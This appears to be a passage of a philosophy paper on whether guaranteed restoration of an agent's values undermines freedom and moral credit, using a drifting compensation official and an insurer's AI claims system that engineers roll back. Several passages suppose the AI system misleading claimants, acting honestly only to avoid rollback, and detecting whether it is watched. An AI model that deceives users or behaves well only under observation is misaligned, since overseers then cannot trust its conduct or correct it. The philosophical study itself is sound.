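No insurer can promise that its system will always return to honesty. If such a system can recognise moral reasons at all, the lack of a guarantee undermines some versions of the freedom-to-fall objection but does not affect others.

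None of these methods has made it impossible for a model to decide on something harmful, and a filter that misses some misleading letters still lets the system's choices affect the claimants who receive them. The versions of the objection about choice and action therefore rest on a false premise here. So does the complaint that a restored agent can't stay fallen, since a system whose fault the auditors never find can go on misleading people for as long as the insurer uses it. And if the system doesn't have to be good, nobody can deny it credit for being good on the ground that it had no choice.

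Harris's complaint about reasoning concerns how a method works, not how often it succeeds, so it applies even when the method fails. Engineers who add a vector to a model's activations bypass whatever reasoning the model has, even if the model is misleading claimants again by the next morning. Similarly, Kurt could have objected to an attempt to brainwash him even if it had failed.

The version of the objection about liberty still partly applies. Since these methods only make wrongdoing rarer, Harris could not say that they remove this liberty completely. But domination requires only the power to interfere. The engineers can load an earlier copy of the system whenever they like, even if they have detected nothing, so their auditors' mistakes do not make the system any less subject to the engineers' power.

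Resting a defence of restoration on auditors' failure to catch every drift would also be unwise. Any freedom the system had because of those failures would shrink whenever auditing improved, even if the system itself stayed the same. And it is hard to believe that an agent is free if its keepers catch 999 of every 1,000 drifts but not if they catch all 1,000.

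## Whether guaranteed restoration removes credit for good conduct

Suppose the auditors at the compensation fund do catch every lapse, so the doctors always bring the official back to honesty. After ten years, a colleague wants to praise her. He could praise her for one honest letter to a claimant, for being honest most of the time, or for recovering from every lapse. He could also say her record shows that she is an honest person, which is a claim about what the record is evidence of, rather than what she deserves credit for. The guarantee of restoration might undermine some of these compliments but not others, so each needs to be considered separately.

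### One honest letter

The day after a treatment, the official writes to tell a woman with a flooded bedroom that the fund will pay for a new carpet. Many philosophers think the official's credit for this letter depends on why she wrote it. Markovits (2010) argues in *Acting for the Right Reasons* that right actions have moral worth only if we perform them for the right reasons. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly takes these to be the reasons that make the action right. She thinks people deserve more praise the more deeply they care about those reasons, even if they don't recognise them as moral. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes he can't do it. Arpaly thinks Huckleberry deserves praise if he can't do it because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself.

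On this view, the official deserves credit if she mentioned the carpet because the woman needs the money and has a right to it, whatever the doctors would have done about a false letter. Arpaly imagines a world where an invisible hand makes the profit motive always lead to right actions. Kant's shopkeeper would be perfectly reliable there but would still deserve no praise for his fair prices. Singh agrees in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality* that extreme reliability is not enough for credit, which depends on a connection between the agent's motive and the rightness of the act. The doctors' guarantee works rather like Arpaly's invisible hand. If reliability that comes from outside the official's motives can't earn her credit, it is hard to see why it should remove any.

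Harris has little reason to disagree about this letter, since the official was free to fall when she wrote it.

The official's treatment the day before raises a harder problem. Persson and Savulescu argue that an idle device takes no credit from anyone, but their argument applies to an official whom the doctors have never had to treat. The doctors treated this official on Monday, and if they hadn't, she would probably have left out the carpet on Tuesday.

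In *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) describe a case like Ben's. A woman called Maxine has put a device in Martha's brain and uses it to make Martha rescue a drowning child. They think Martha is not responsible for the rescue. Like Maxine, the doctors actually intervened.

However, the doctors changed what the official cared about and then left her to decide what to write. Maxine's device produced Martha's decision itself, so Martha's own reasons played no part in it. The official read in the file that the woman had lost a carpet, and she would have written something else if the bedroom had had a tiled floor. She wrote the letter because she cares about claimants, even though she cares about them because of the treatment.

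Someone could still object that the doctors made her care in a way that bypassed her reasoning. This objection is serious against implanting new values but weaker against restoring old ones, because the official formed her honest values herself in the years before she took the post. Similarly, a surgeon who repairs a pianist's hand makes the next concert possible, but the audience is right to applaud the pianist, who learned to play before the injury.

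Her honesty being only a day old doesn't count against the letter either. Arpaly describes a teacher who never cared about his students until he read a novel about a school and came to care about them deeply. If his concern really is deep, it is worth as much as that of a colleague who has cared for decades. Other people may sensibly wait to see whether it lasts, but waiting tests how deep his concern is without making it deeper.

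### Agents who cannot do wrong

Suppose the treatment works so well that the official cannot bring herself to lie for some weeks afterwards. During those weeks she lacks the freedom that Harris thinks virtue requires, and it is more debatable whether she deserves credit for her letters.

Susan Wolf holds that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise does not, so she would still praise someone who could not have acted badly. She defends this asymmetry in *Asymmetrical freedom* (1980) and develops it later in *Freedom within Reason*, which Fischer and Ravizza review. In the book, she argues that the freedom that matters is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. One of her examples is a woman who sees a boy drowning and, given her character, cannot fail to jump in, because she understands the situation so well and is so strongly committed to helping. Wolf also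 asks why anyone would want the power to act against everything that reason recommends.

Harris might answer that the official has a reason to lie, since lying would please her superior, and that he wants her to be free to weigh that reason. But she can weigh it and still be unable to act on it. Similarly, Wolf's woman on the beach could notice that the water is cold and still be unable to let a boy drown because of it.

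In *Alternatives and Responsibility*, Moya explains the asymmetry differently. We normally ask whether someone could have done otherwise only when we think she *should* have done otherwise. Martin Luther supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to take back his religious views. His admirers see his inability to recant as a sign of integrity and praise him more for it. If a man said the same words while beating a beggar, we would suspect something was wrong with his reason or his moral sense.

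Moya also relies on the maxim that "ought" implies "can". As with Frankfurt's Jones and Anna, the maxim can support a need for alternatives only where someone has done wrong. Fischer and Ravizza reject the asymmetry because, like Frankfurt, they think even blame does not require alternatives. This dispute does not affect the official's credit, since both sides agree that a person can deserve praise for an act she could not have avoided.

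*Freedom and Reason*, a critique of Wolf that draws on the medieval philosopher Anselm of Canterbury, objects that she assumes answers to two questions without arguing for them: whether a free agent needs several possible courses of action, and whether a free agent must be the ultimate source of what she does. The second question is more troublesome for the official, because her present honesty came from the doctors.

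Anselm offers doubtful support for the view that freedom requires the ability to do wrong. In *On Freedom of Choice*, written in the 1080s, he defines freedom of choice as the power to keep one's will upright for the sake of uprightness itself. He denies that the power to sin is any part of it. He thinks God and the good angels, who cannot sin, are freer than we are. By this standard, an official who could not lie would be freer than one who could.

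But in *On the Fall of the Devil*, Anselm also explains how the angels came to be like this. They were once able to abandon justice, as the devil did, but they held on to it, and God rewarded them by making them unable to fall. So they can take some credit for their present goodness because of what they did when they had a choice. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen defends a similar thesis, that people are responsible for what they have done only if they have been able to act otherwise on at least one occasion. The official had such an occasion with every letter she wrote before the treatment, but an AI system incapable of deceit from its first day would never have had one.

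Immanuel Kant's idea of a holy will supports Harris more. A holy will, such as God's, has no desires that conflict with morality. Kant says that "ought" doesn't apply to it, because it already wants to do whatever the moral law requires. He thinks such a will is perfectly good, but he understands virtue as moral strength in a struggle against contrary desires, so a holy will has no need or occasion for virtue. If the doctors removed every temptation to deceive, the official would move a little way from virtue towards holiness. But ordinary restoration gives her back the values she had in January, along with the fondness for praise that later led her astray, so she still has something to struggle against.

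### Telling the truth to avoid the doctors

The guarantee can reduce the official's credit indirectly by changing why she behaves well. Suppose she hates the treatment and mentions carpets to keep the doctors away. She then deserves no more credit than the shopkeeper does for his fair prices.

She is more likely to have both motives. *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives* (Fearnley, 2022) discusses a politician who volunteers at a food bank because it will help her career and because she wants to relieve suffering. Either motive alone would have been enough. If we praise every act of this kind, we may praise people who did right only because it happened to serve their interests, but if we praise none, we deny credit to someone who helps a friend move house both because he promised to and because he enjoys it.

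Fearnley proposes that the politician deserves praise only if her better motive would have been strong enough in a range of normal circumstances, including some where the two motives conflict. They would conflict, for instance, if journalists planned to mock her visit because her own welfare cuts had sent people to the food bank. The obvious test for the official is a month when the auditors are on strike and she knows nobody will read her letters. If she still mentions carpets, her fear of the doctors does not reduce the credit she deserves. An AI system that could foresee a rollback might also tell the truth to keep its present values. The same test would apply, though engineers would have trouble convincing a capable system that nobody was watching.

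### Staying honest for ten years

Fearnley applies this idea to all praise, including praise for a single act. She imagines Kirke, who gives a £500 bonus to charity for good reasons. His gift was almost an accident, and he deserves little credit for it, if he would have kept the money when hungry or irritable, or after forgetting his banking details. Only normal circumstances matter, so a woman who runs a marathon for charity deserves no less credit even though she would have dropped out with a broken ankle.

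This counts against the official, because pressure to save money is a normal part of her work and her honesty survives it for only a few months. On Fearnley's account, even the letters she wrote in January, before the pressure began, may deserve rather little praise. The doctors are not to blame for that, since an official with the same weakness and no doctors would lose just as much credit. But they cannot restore the credit either, because they ensure only that her honesty returns after it has given way, and Fearnley's test is whether her own motive would have held.

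Other philosophers think Fearnley's test asks too much of a single act. Markovits describes a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to save strangers, although he would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him at the same moment. She thinks he deserves no less credit for the rescue. Fearnley replies that such a coincidence would not be normal. That reply works for the dog-lover, but other cases are more ordinary. A father who usually forgets his promises may keep one because he sees how much it means to his daughter. He deserves credit for keeping it, even though he is unreliable about promises in general. It seems better to give the official credit for her honest letter and to count her weakness against her steadiness.

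Steadiness matters to claimants as well. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Philip Pettit argues that some goods depend on what people would do in other circumstances as well as on what they actually do. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, each of these "rich" goods provides a "thin" good robustly, as a friend provides favour and an honest person provides truth-telling. Pettit adds in *Restating the claims* that such goods guard us against our vulnerability to other people, for instance to their not telling us the truth. So besides a true letter, the woman with the flooded bedroom could want to be dealing with someone who would have told her the truth even if it had been inconvenient.

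Guaranteed restoration gives her some of this robustness. If the official had been lying that month, the auditors would have found out and the fund could have corrected the payment. But it comes from the auditors and the doctors. According to the University of Oxford's *Making Good 1*, a summary of one of Pettit's lectures, the good of robust concern comes about through a person's own virtuous dispositions, not just through their actions. By this standard, the fund could be honest even though the official who writes its letters is not.

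*Consequentialism and Robust Goods* (2019) argues that Pettit's wider theory fails because it implies very implausible judgements about value. But we can ask whose dispositions keep the letters true without deciding how much the resulting good is worth.

The official deserves more credit for how reliable her conduct is if she arranged the safeguards herself. A forgetful man who sets three alarms so that he always gives his mother her medicine on time is reliable, and he deserves credit for setting them. Similarly, an official who knew her weakness and asked for the audits and the treatment could take some credit for her ten years of good conduct. If the fund imposed them on her, that part of the credit belongs to the fund.

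### Coming back

Guaranteed restoration undermines praise for recovering more than any other kind of praise. In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024) examine a moral version of an objection that critics usually make to drugs in sport and study.

1. When someone achieves a moral aim by using an enhancer, her own effort and ability play a smaller part.
2. The praise she deserves for a moral achievement depends on a substantial use of her own effort and ability.
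3. So an enhancer reduces the praise she deserves for the achievement.

Gordon and colleagues imagine two women, Alison and Beth, who lose their tempers, hold grudges and cheat on their taxes. Alison spends years practising better habits and thinking about why they matter. Beth cannot be bothered, and takes a pill that gives her exactly the character Alison ends up with. Even if Beth's improvement is just as deep and lasting, many people will feel that she has achieved less. Gordon and colleagues cite preliminary research suggesting that lay people, at least in Germany, commonly tie this sort of praise to effort.

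The paper accepts the objection for *determinative* enhancers, which bring about the improvement by themselves, and cites the God Machine as a similar case. This concession is notable because Savulescu co-wrote the paper. It rejects the objection for *facilitative* enhancers, which help people to improve through their own reflection and practice. A pill that made the moral lessons of a Tolstoy novel more vivid would be facilitative, since the reader would still have to read and think about the book.

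Restoration makes the official honest on Monday afternoon whether or not she has made any effort, so she deserves no praise for the change itself. Anselm held a similar view of people who have abandoned uprightness. He thought they still had the power to keep it if they had it, much as people in a dark room still have the power of sight, but that they could not get it back by themselves. He considered God's restoring it a greater miracle than raising the dead, and the credit for such a return belongs to God.

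Gordon and colleagues argue that even a determinative treatment reduces a person's credit only for the particular change it produces. They discuss a person with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who becomes less prone to violent outbursts after taking Ritalin. He may deserve no credit for being calmer, but he may deserve some for choosing to deal with his anger, and more for what he works out about his life once he can think before he acts. The official could likewise earn credit for volunteering on Monday, and for finding the man with the flooded kitchen on Tuesday and apologising to him.

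Volunteering may deserve credit even if it took no effort. Gordon and colleagues draw on Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt, who argue that praise depends on a commitment to a worthwhile goal that involves sacrifice, rather than on effort. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young Frenchman must choose between joining the Resistance and looking after his mother. Even if he decided instantly, he would be giving up something of great value. An official who asks for restoration likewise gives up her superior's approval and perhaps a promotion. This argument applies only to people who agree to the treatment, and Gordon and colleagues limit their discussion to voluntary enhancement.

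A facilitative kind of restoration would leave the official more to be proud of. One of the paper's examples comes close to this. In a trial that used psilocybin, the drug in "magic" mushrooms, to help people quit smoking, one participant said the experience had not changed their values but had brought more of them back to mind. If a drug reminded the official of what she used to care about, she could compare that with the June letter and decide for herself what to do. But she might also decide to keep lying. The paper cites people who kept authoritarian views after taking psychedelics, or whose views became more extreme.

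The fund could try this kind of restoration first and still keep its guarantee. It could show her the letter, offer her help, and send for the doctors only if she was still dishonest after a month. If she became honest again within the month for good reasons, the doctors, like the freaky mechanism, would have done nothing, and she would deserve the credit for her recovery. She would lose that credit only if the doctors had to act.

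A good teacher and a hard-working pupil can both deserve full praise for the same examination result, so credit is not a fixed sum that the official and the doctors have to share. Michael Sandel has said that when a drug produces a success, the credit belongs to the pharmacist. That seems right about Monday's change of heart, but the doctors' skill on Monday does not reduce the credit the official deserves for reading a file carefully on Tuesday.

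### Two officials with the same record

A long record is often the only evidence we have of someone's character. Arpaly describes Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in 26 years. We admire his attendance because it suggests that he is devoted to his students. If we learned that he would have been just as punctual managing children in a dangerous fireworks factory, we would stop admiring it. A good record can mislead us in a different way when someone else keeps repairing it.

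Suppose that each month an honest official starts to drift with probability *d*, and a dishonest one returns to honesty with probability *r*. Let *g* be the share of months in which she is honest. In the long run there must be as many returns as lapses, so

g × d = (1 − g) × r, which gives g = r / (r + d).

Ruth has no doctors to restore her when she lapses. Her monthly chance of lapsing, *d*, is 0.02 and her monthly chance of recovering, *r*, is 0.1, so she is honest in 0.1/0.12, or 83.3%, of months. Clara lapses ten times as often, with a *d* of 0.2, but doctors always restore her the next month, so her *r* is 1. She is honest in 1/1.2 of months, which is also 83.3%.

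| | Ruth | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Share of honest months | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Average run of honest months | 50 | 5 |
| Average length of a lapse, in months | 10 | 1 |
| Average number of lapses in ten years | 2 | 20 |
| Chance that an honest month leads to twelve more in a row | 78% | 7% |

A claimant who writes to the fund in a random month is equally likely to get an honest answer from either woman. A claimant whose case will take a year is better off with Ruth if she is honest when the case begins. If she isn't, Clara is better, because Ruth's lapses tend to last most of a year.

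An observer who sees only the total number of honest months cannot tell the two apart. With a month-by-month log, the observer could see that Clara lapses far more often, so how easily she drifts is visible despite the guarantee. But the doctors end every lapse within a month, so nobody learns whether she would have come back by herself the following week or never. Ten more years of the same arrangement would not supply this evidence, which is important for judging a person.

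Suppose we learned that Clara's chance of recovering unaided is the same as Ruth's, 0.1 a month. Without the doctors she would be honest in 0.1/0.3, or a third, of months, which is about 40 months over ten years. With them she is honest in 100, so the doctors are responsible for the other 60. If she wrote the letters in all 100 months because claimants needed the money, she still deserves full credit for every one of those months, not 40% of the credit for her record. But she can't take credit for there being so many honest months.

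The comparison would be fairer if both women had doctors. Ruth would then be honest in 1/1.02, or 98%, of months, and the difference between them would show even in the totals. A reference for either of them should include how many times the doctors had to step in.

### Praising the claims system

The insurer's system has less to be praised for than the official, even if it is a moral agent. It makes no effort to recover when engineers load an earlier copy, and it didn't ask them to. The engineers are also responsible for whatever steadiness it shows over the years. And the official formed her restored values before anyone treated her, whereas the developers created the values in the first week's copy. The only credit the system might still deserve is for an individual honest letter.

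Whether the system could earn even that depends on a dispute that hardly affects the official. Singh argues that an agent deserves credit for doing right only if the agent is moved by moral reasons *as* moral reasons. In one of Singh's cases, a surgeon called Jack saves a stranger bitten by a snake. Jack sees nothing morally significant in saving lives, which interests him much as draining venom might interest someone else. Singh doubts that Jack deserves any credit for the rescue. The official can pass this test because she knows that it is wrong to deceive people about carpets. A system that had learned to care about claimants without any idea of right and wrong would fail it, though Arpaly might praise the system for the same reason that she praises Huckleberry Finn.

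Singh's test seems too strict for Huckleberry, at least as Arpaly reads him, but the case for it is stronger with a machine. Huckleberry responds to Jim in many ways, and even finds himself apologising to him. A system that mentioned carpets only because accurate letters had scored well in training would be more like Jack with his venom. To tell whether the system cared about claimants, engineers would have to look at how it treated them when accuracy was not at stake.

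People may well praise the system without settling any of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* points out that we often praise buildings, works of art and loyal pets, although we could not blame them. Such praise means that something is good of its kind, without implying that it deserves credit. Vilhauer (2015), in *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible*, argues that even if praise and blame require the same sort of control, we need stronger reasons to believe someone had that control to blame them than to praise them, because blame can do serious harm. So a claimant who thanks the system for telling her about the carpet does it no injustice if it turns out not to be a moral agent, and for the same reason her thanks are poor evidence that it is one.

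## Whether the freedom is worth the harm it allows, and who may take it away

After restoration, the compensation official still gets credit for each honest letter, but she can't stay dishonest for as long as she likes. Claimants would not much regret her losing that freedom. Harris's argument depends on the opposite judgement, that losing the freedom to fall is worse than the harm people do with it. Even if he is wrong, it doesn't follow that her employers should be the ones to take it away.

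### Little Alex

In *A Clockwork Orange*, the prison chaplain wonders whether a man who chooses to be bad is in some way better than a man who has goodness forced on him. Hauskeller defends this suggestion, which he calls the Little Alex problem, in *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?* (2017). He admits that it looks paradoxical, because a world without evil deeds seems better than a world full of them. Anyone who prefers the second world has to say that the bad can sometimes be better than the good, and Hauskeller thinks it can.

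This commits him to ranking four kinds of world. In the best, people are free to do wrong but do right. In the second best, they are free to do wrong and do it. In the third, they do right because they cannot do otherwise, and in the worst, they do wrong without freedom.

The philosopher John Danaher replied in 2018 that moral freedom is probably not good in itself. He thinks it works more like a catalyst, making good deeds better and bad deeds worse. On his view, a world of free wrongdoers ranks last among the worlds being compared, rather than second.

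Suppose a good deed that nobody chose freely is worth 10 points, and a bad one −10. If freedom is good in itself, it adds a fixed amount, say 25, to the value of either deed. If it is a catalyst, it multiplies the value of either, say by two.

| | Freedom adds 25 | Freedom doubles the value |
|---|---|---|
| Free, does right | 35 | 20 |
| Free, does wrong | 15 | −20 |
| Not free, does right | 10 | 10 |
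| Not free, does wrong | −10 | −10 |

Danaher's ranking fits what most people think about single acts. Suppose one driver kills a child because he has his first epileptic seizure at the wheel, and another kills a child by deliberately steering at her. Most people wouldn't think the second death is less bad because the driver chose it freely. Hauskeller could answer that he is comparing whole worlds, and that a world where nobody can do wrong contains no moral goodness. But that would show only that moral goodness requires some freedom, not that a world where free people mostly do wrong is better than one where nobody can.

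The two views also differ on how much people's use of their freedom matters. If freedom doubles the value of every act and free people do right in a share *p* of their acts, the average value of an act is 20*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 40*p* − 20. A world where everyone has to do right averages 10 points, so the free world is better only if *p* is more than three quarters. If freedom instead adds 25 points, the free world is better even if everyone in it always does wrong.

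Restoration does rather well on Danaher's view. Clara, the official who drifts easily, was honest in a third of her months without doctors and in five sixths with them. By the doubling rule, her average is about −7 without the doctors and about 13 with them. A device that blocked every lie would score 10. So the doctors do better than either alternative, as long as Clara's conduct under their care is free. If it isn't, the doubling no longer applies and her average falls to about 7, below the device's 10.

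### God's reasons for allowing evil

Douglas notices that Harris's position resembles an old defence of belief in God. According to the argument from evil, an all-powerful, all-knowing and good God would not allow people to do evil, and since people do it, no such God exists. The free-will defence is the reply that people do evil because God made them free, and that their freedom outweighs the evil.

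The philosopher J. L. Mackie attacked this defence in *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955). He argued that if a person can freely choose the good on one occasion, it is possible for her to freely choose it on every occasion. God therefore did not have to choose between making robots and making sinners, because he could have made people who would always freely do right. Mackie thought that God's failure to do so was inconsistent with his being both all-powerful and wholly good.

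Alvin Plantinga answered in the 1970s that even an all-powerful God might not have had this option. He imagines a corrupt mayor, Curley, who would take a certain bribe if he were offered it and free to refuse. If God allows the offer and leaves Curley free, Curley takes the money, and if God makes him refuse, he does not refuse freely. So God cannot bring about a world in which Curley receives this offer and freely turns it down, even though such a world is logically possible.

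Plantinga then suggests that every person God could have created might, like Curley, do wrong at least once if left free, a condition he calls transworld depravity. In that case God could not have created free people who never do wrong. Plantinga wants to show only that God and evil could exist together, so his suggestion has to be possible but need not be true.

Harris can't easily use this answer, because Plantinga assumes that a choice is not free if earlier causes settle it, and Harris thinks some version of compatibilism is probably right. If it is, a person whose character and circumstances guaranteed that she would refuse every bribe could still refuse freely, and Mackie's better world is possible. The chaplain's choice between a free villain and a tame one then leaves out the person who freely does right, which is the kind of person Persson and Savulescu hope to produce by improving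 motives. In his second reply to Hauskeller, Danaher likewise doubts that moral enhancement would undermine moral freedom at all.

Doctors and engineers can't do what Mackie says an omnipotent God could do, which is to make beings who always freely choose the good. Nobody knows how to make an official or a claims system that will always freely tell the truth, so somebody has to keep correcting both.

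The free-will defence is also a poor guide for bystanders. Douglas points out that if you see one person about to murder another, you should stop him, even though this restricts his freedom to do evil. He thinks the obvious explanation is that the badness of the murder outweighs the value of this freedom. Harris might reply that a bystander takes away one opportunity and leaves the man as capable of murder as before, while the God Machine permanently takes away the ability. That difference is real, but a murder also takes away all the victim's freedom, so even someone who valued only freedom would have a reason to prevent it.

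### Freedom or survival

In a passage Douglas quotes, Harris says he "would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival". He admits he might lack the courage when the time came, but he believes that freedom is at least as precious as life and perhaps more so.

Harris's choice is admirable as a decision about his own life, but it is much less persuasive as an answer to Persson and Savulescu, who fear that a few people will destroy everyone. Most of the dead would not have made that choice, and an act that ended worthwhile life on Earth would leave nobody free to fall. The official's case is similar on a very small scale, because the harm her freedom allows falls on the man with the flooded kitchen, who loses his carpet, rather than on her.

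Persson and Savulescu use Ivan Karamazov's protest to make this point about victims. Ivan then asks his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, whether he would agree to make all of humanity happy by torturing one small child, and Alyosha says he would not. Harris, by contrast, has called the God Machine "a million times worse than Milton's God", who permits such things for the sake of freedom. Persson and Savulescu reply that the value of the freedom to commit an atrocity is negligible compared with the victim's suffering. They add that a right to autonomy does not include a right to torture children, so they count it in the machine's favour that it would prevent such torture.

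They are surely right about torture. But they also hold that interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse, which is why their machine doesn't intervene in petty theft. A false letter about a carpet is closer to petty theft than to torture, so their argument is little help to the fund in defending its doctors.

DeGrazia is more willing to give up some freedom for other benefits. He would accept moral bioenhancement that reduced everyone's freedom by a quarter if it ended war and starvation and gave everyone the basic necessities of life. He also imagines a brain implant that changes a man's mind whenever he forms an intention to rape someone or molest a child, and has no other effect. DeGrazia thinks the man loses nothing of much value, and may even be freer overall because he stays out of prison.

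Nobody knows how to measure a quarter of a person's freedom, but the example is still effective because few people would choose to keep the wars. The implant is harder to compare with the fund's case, because it removes one narrow ability, while restoration replaces the outlook behind everything the official decides, and does so to prevent much smaller wrongs.

The fund could also prevent these harms in other ways, such as by dismissing the official. She could then no longer mislead claimants, but she would remain free to think that honesty is for fools. So the harm she does at work isn't enough to justify restoring her. The fund has to show that restoring her is better than dismissing her, which it may be able to do if she would rather keep her job. If she doesn't agree to be restored, dismissal seems more respectful.

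The insurer could likewise stop using its claims system. But a system that only settles claims would have nothing else to go back to. If anything can be good or bad for such a system, switching it off forever might be worse for it than a rollback.

### Too little value or too much

Pugh thinks objections like Harris's face a dilemma. For them to show that we should not impose moral enhancement, the freedom it takes away must be valuable enough to outweigh the harm that enhancement would prevent. But if that freedom is so valuable that nobody may ever violate it, then practices almost everyone accepts would be wrong too.

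Prison is the plainest example of such a practice. It removes a person's freedom to do many kinds of wrong, and people usually defend it partly as deserved punishment. Pugh points out that this defence does not apply to preventive detention, in which the state goes on holding people who have already served a sentence that fits their crime. It holds them only to prevent harm, because assessors consider them likely to offend again. Anyone who thinks the freedom to fall outweighs such harm has to oppose preventive detention, and perhaps many ordinary sentences too.

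According to Pugh, the usual version of Harris's objection fails because it never explains why the freedom to do serious wrong should outweigh the interests of victims. Versions that do explain this tend to fail for a different reason. On Pugh's Aristotelian reading of Harris, for example, the freedom to fall makes human flourishing possible. By the parity principle, calming a prisoner by painting his cell pink would then also threaten his chance of flourishing.

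Hauskeller's argument has the same problem. As Pugh describes the argument, moral enhancement lets some people engineer how others think and feel. We might then stop seeing one another as free and equal, and human beings would become means to the end of morality. This explains why the freedom matters more than preventing harm, since morality itself depends on people seeing one another as free and equal. But somebody also chose the pink paint to change how prisoners feel, and it is hard to believe that this put morality itself at risk.

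Harris could not simply borrow this explanation either, because it comes from Habermas's argument against the genetic enhancement of children, and Harris was one of that argument's harshest critics.

A critic could avoid the problem by giving the freedom to fall only moderate value. Pugh notes that if other values sometimes outweigh this freedom, it is easier to believe that drugs and pink walls both reduce it, because the loss may be justified. The loss would then have to be weighed against other values in each case, and Harris could no longer rule out a treatment merely by showing that it makes people less free.

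The dilemma applies less neatly to guaranteed restoration than to a calming drug. Prisons, probation officers and compulsory courses on professional ethics all press people to change, but none of them guarantees that a person will return to her earlier values. A critic could therefore value the freedom to stay fallen very highly without condemning these practices. The nearest accepted practice is probably compulsory psychiatric treatment, which tries to return a patient with psychosis to her former state of mind. Doctors justify this by saying that the illness has damaged her judgement, but that justification doesn't cover the official, whose judgement is sound even though she uses it to cheat people.

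But she would still have to show that her freedom to remain a liar has some value to weigh against her claimants' losses, and the first side of the dilemma is as difficult for her as it is for Harris.

### The kindly slave-owner

The discussion so far has assumed that someone competent and well-meaning is in charge. *Better living through chemistry* argues that the main threat to freedom comes from the power enhancers would hold over the people they enhance.

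Sparrow relies here on a case from Philip Pettit. A slave has a kind master who could interfere in any part of his life but happens not to, so the slave does as he likes. Pettit thinks the slave is obviously still unfree, because everything he does depends on his master staying in a good mood. Pettit calls this domination.

Persson and Savulescu's argument about the idle device doesn't answer this objection. They say that the God Machine doesn't reduce the credit Anna deserves for giving her uncle the right dose, because it played no part in her decision. But the master plays no part in the slave's decisions either, and the slave is still unfree. Sparrow adds that a machine able to change Anna's mind about murder could change her mind about anything else. He concludes that the machine takes away people's freedom altogether when it takes away their freedom to fall.

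That conclusion goes too far if the machine can only prevent grave wrongs. Pettit holds that laws interfere with what people do but need not dominate anyone, if those subject to them can control how the state uses its power. An imaginary machine with a fixed and very short list of forbidden acts might be more like a law than a master, but Sparrow worries about the people who could rewrite the list.

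Sparrow also uses the idea of power to explain why teaching differs from treatment. A teacher has to be ready to justify herself to the pupil, who may change the teacher's mind, whereas a doctor who alters the pupil's brain needs only a method that works. Sparrow thinks this difference affects the pupil's freedom even if both methods leave her brain in the same state. He accepts in a note that some of what parents do to small children is plain conditioning, but he thinks parents still owe their children a justification that the children could one day accept.

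Danaher, who doubts that moral enhancement undermines freedom, can answer that people can be enhanced without anyone gaining power over them, as when James, the biased judge, takes a drug he chose himself. Sparrow agrees about cases like this. He says that at worst an earlier self tyrannises a later one, and that people have a right, within limits, to do that to themselves. *What Price Freedom?* (2017) likewise suggests that overriding what someone wants now can serve their autonomy in the long run.

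This helps an official who asked for restoration when she took the post. In January she bound her September self, much as Ulysses had his crew bind him. But Ulysses told his crew exactly when to ignore him, and the danger ended once the ship had passed the Sirens. The official's agreement has no end date, and it lets the auditors and doctors decide what counts as moral drift. Unless she can cancel it while she is honest and challenge their findings when they accuse her, she has also given them a good deal of power over her.

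### Who checks the machine

Harris asks how anyone would regulate or challenge the God Machine, or even review what it does. Liberal democracies provide ways to do all of this with those who govern. Persson and Savulescu concede that their original article did not discuss this, and propose that an elected assembly review the machine regularly.

The assembly would decide about borderline kinds of act. If people began to commit some permitted wrong very often, for example, the case for blocking it would become stronger. Other kinds of act would be outside its control. Killing and torturing innocent people who have not consented would be on a black list for ever, and other acts would be on a white list for ever. If members of the assembly were about to move one of these acts to the other list, the machine would stop them. Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy, but they reply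 that democracy is fallible, since Germany elected Hitler in 1933. (Strictly, President Hindenburg appointed him, after his party had won more seats than any other.)

Even on Pettit's view, there is a case for permanent lists. A constitution that puts certain rights beyond the reach of a majority protects people from domination by that majority, and a white list that included criticising the government would do the same. But the machine would enforce the lists by changing people's minds without their noticing, so a member who had been about to vote for a change would find that she no longer wanted it. Nobody in the assembly could be sure that a vote to leave the machine alone was the members' own decision. When a court strikes down a law, the law's supporters can at least still believe in it and complain.

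Sparrow raises the earlier problem of how such a machine would get into the right hands. Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement because they think people are not good enough to handle the technology they already have. But the same people would be in charge of the enhancement. Sparrow thinks governments would find it much easier to make people docile than to make them act for the right reasons. To trust a government with such a technology, we would first need strong democratic institutions and educated citizens who respect one another's rights. He suspects that if we had those, we could deal with war and climate change without moral enhancement.

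He also expects rulers to claim that science has shown they are morally superior. The claim would be hard to disprove, because people disagree about what it means to be moral and researchers tend to find what they hope for. On a smaller scale, a fund that wanted its officials to pay out less could similarly call it drift whenever one of them became more generous.

### Mistaking progress for drift

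Restorers with good intentions can also go wrong. Douglas, who defends moral enhancement, acknowledges that its history is worrying. In 1969 the Yale physiologist José Delgado published a book about controlling behaviour by stimulating the brain electrically. He had used this method to stop a charging bull a few feet away from him, and to send a woman who was calmly playing the guitar into a sudden rage. He hoped his methods would help create a "less cruel, happier, and better man". Within months, other scientists were defending brain stimulation as a way to quell civil rights riots, and researchers later used it to try to "cure" homosexuality.

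These scientists seem to have mistaken justified anger for a disorder and harmless love for a vice. Douglas does not think that the risk of making people worse rules out such methods. He points out that many medical treatments are also blunt and risky, and that we respond by using them carefully and trying to make them more precise. He adds that nobody has yet done the historical study needed to show whether direct attempts to improve people's emotions have usually made them worse. This is a fair answer for someone like James, who can stop taking his drug if it makes him colder, but it is less comforting for people who have no say in their treatment.

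Restoration is especially prone to this kind of mistake because it treats the agent's earlier values as the standard. When Huckleberry Finn decides not to turn Jim in, he is convinced he is becoming wicked. If his town had employed restorers, they would have agreed with him and returned him to the values he grew up with. He might have asked them to, so the rule against restoring an agent without consent would not have protected him or Jim.

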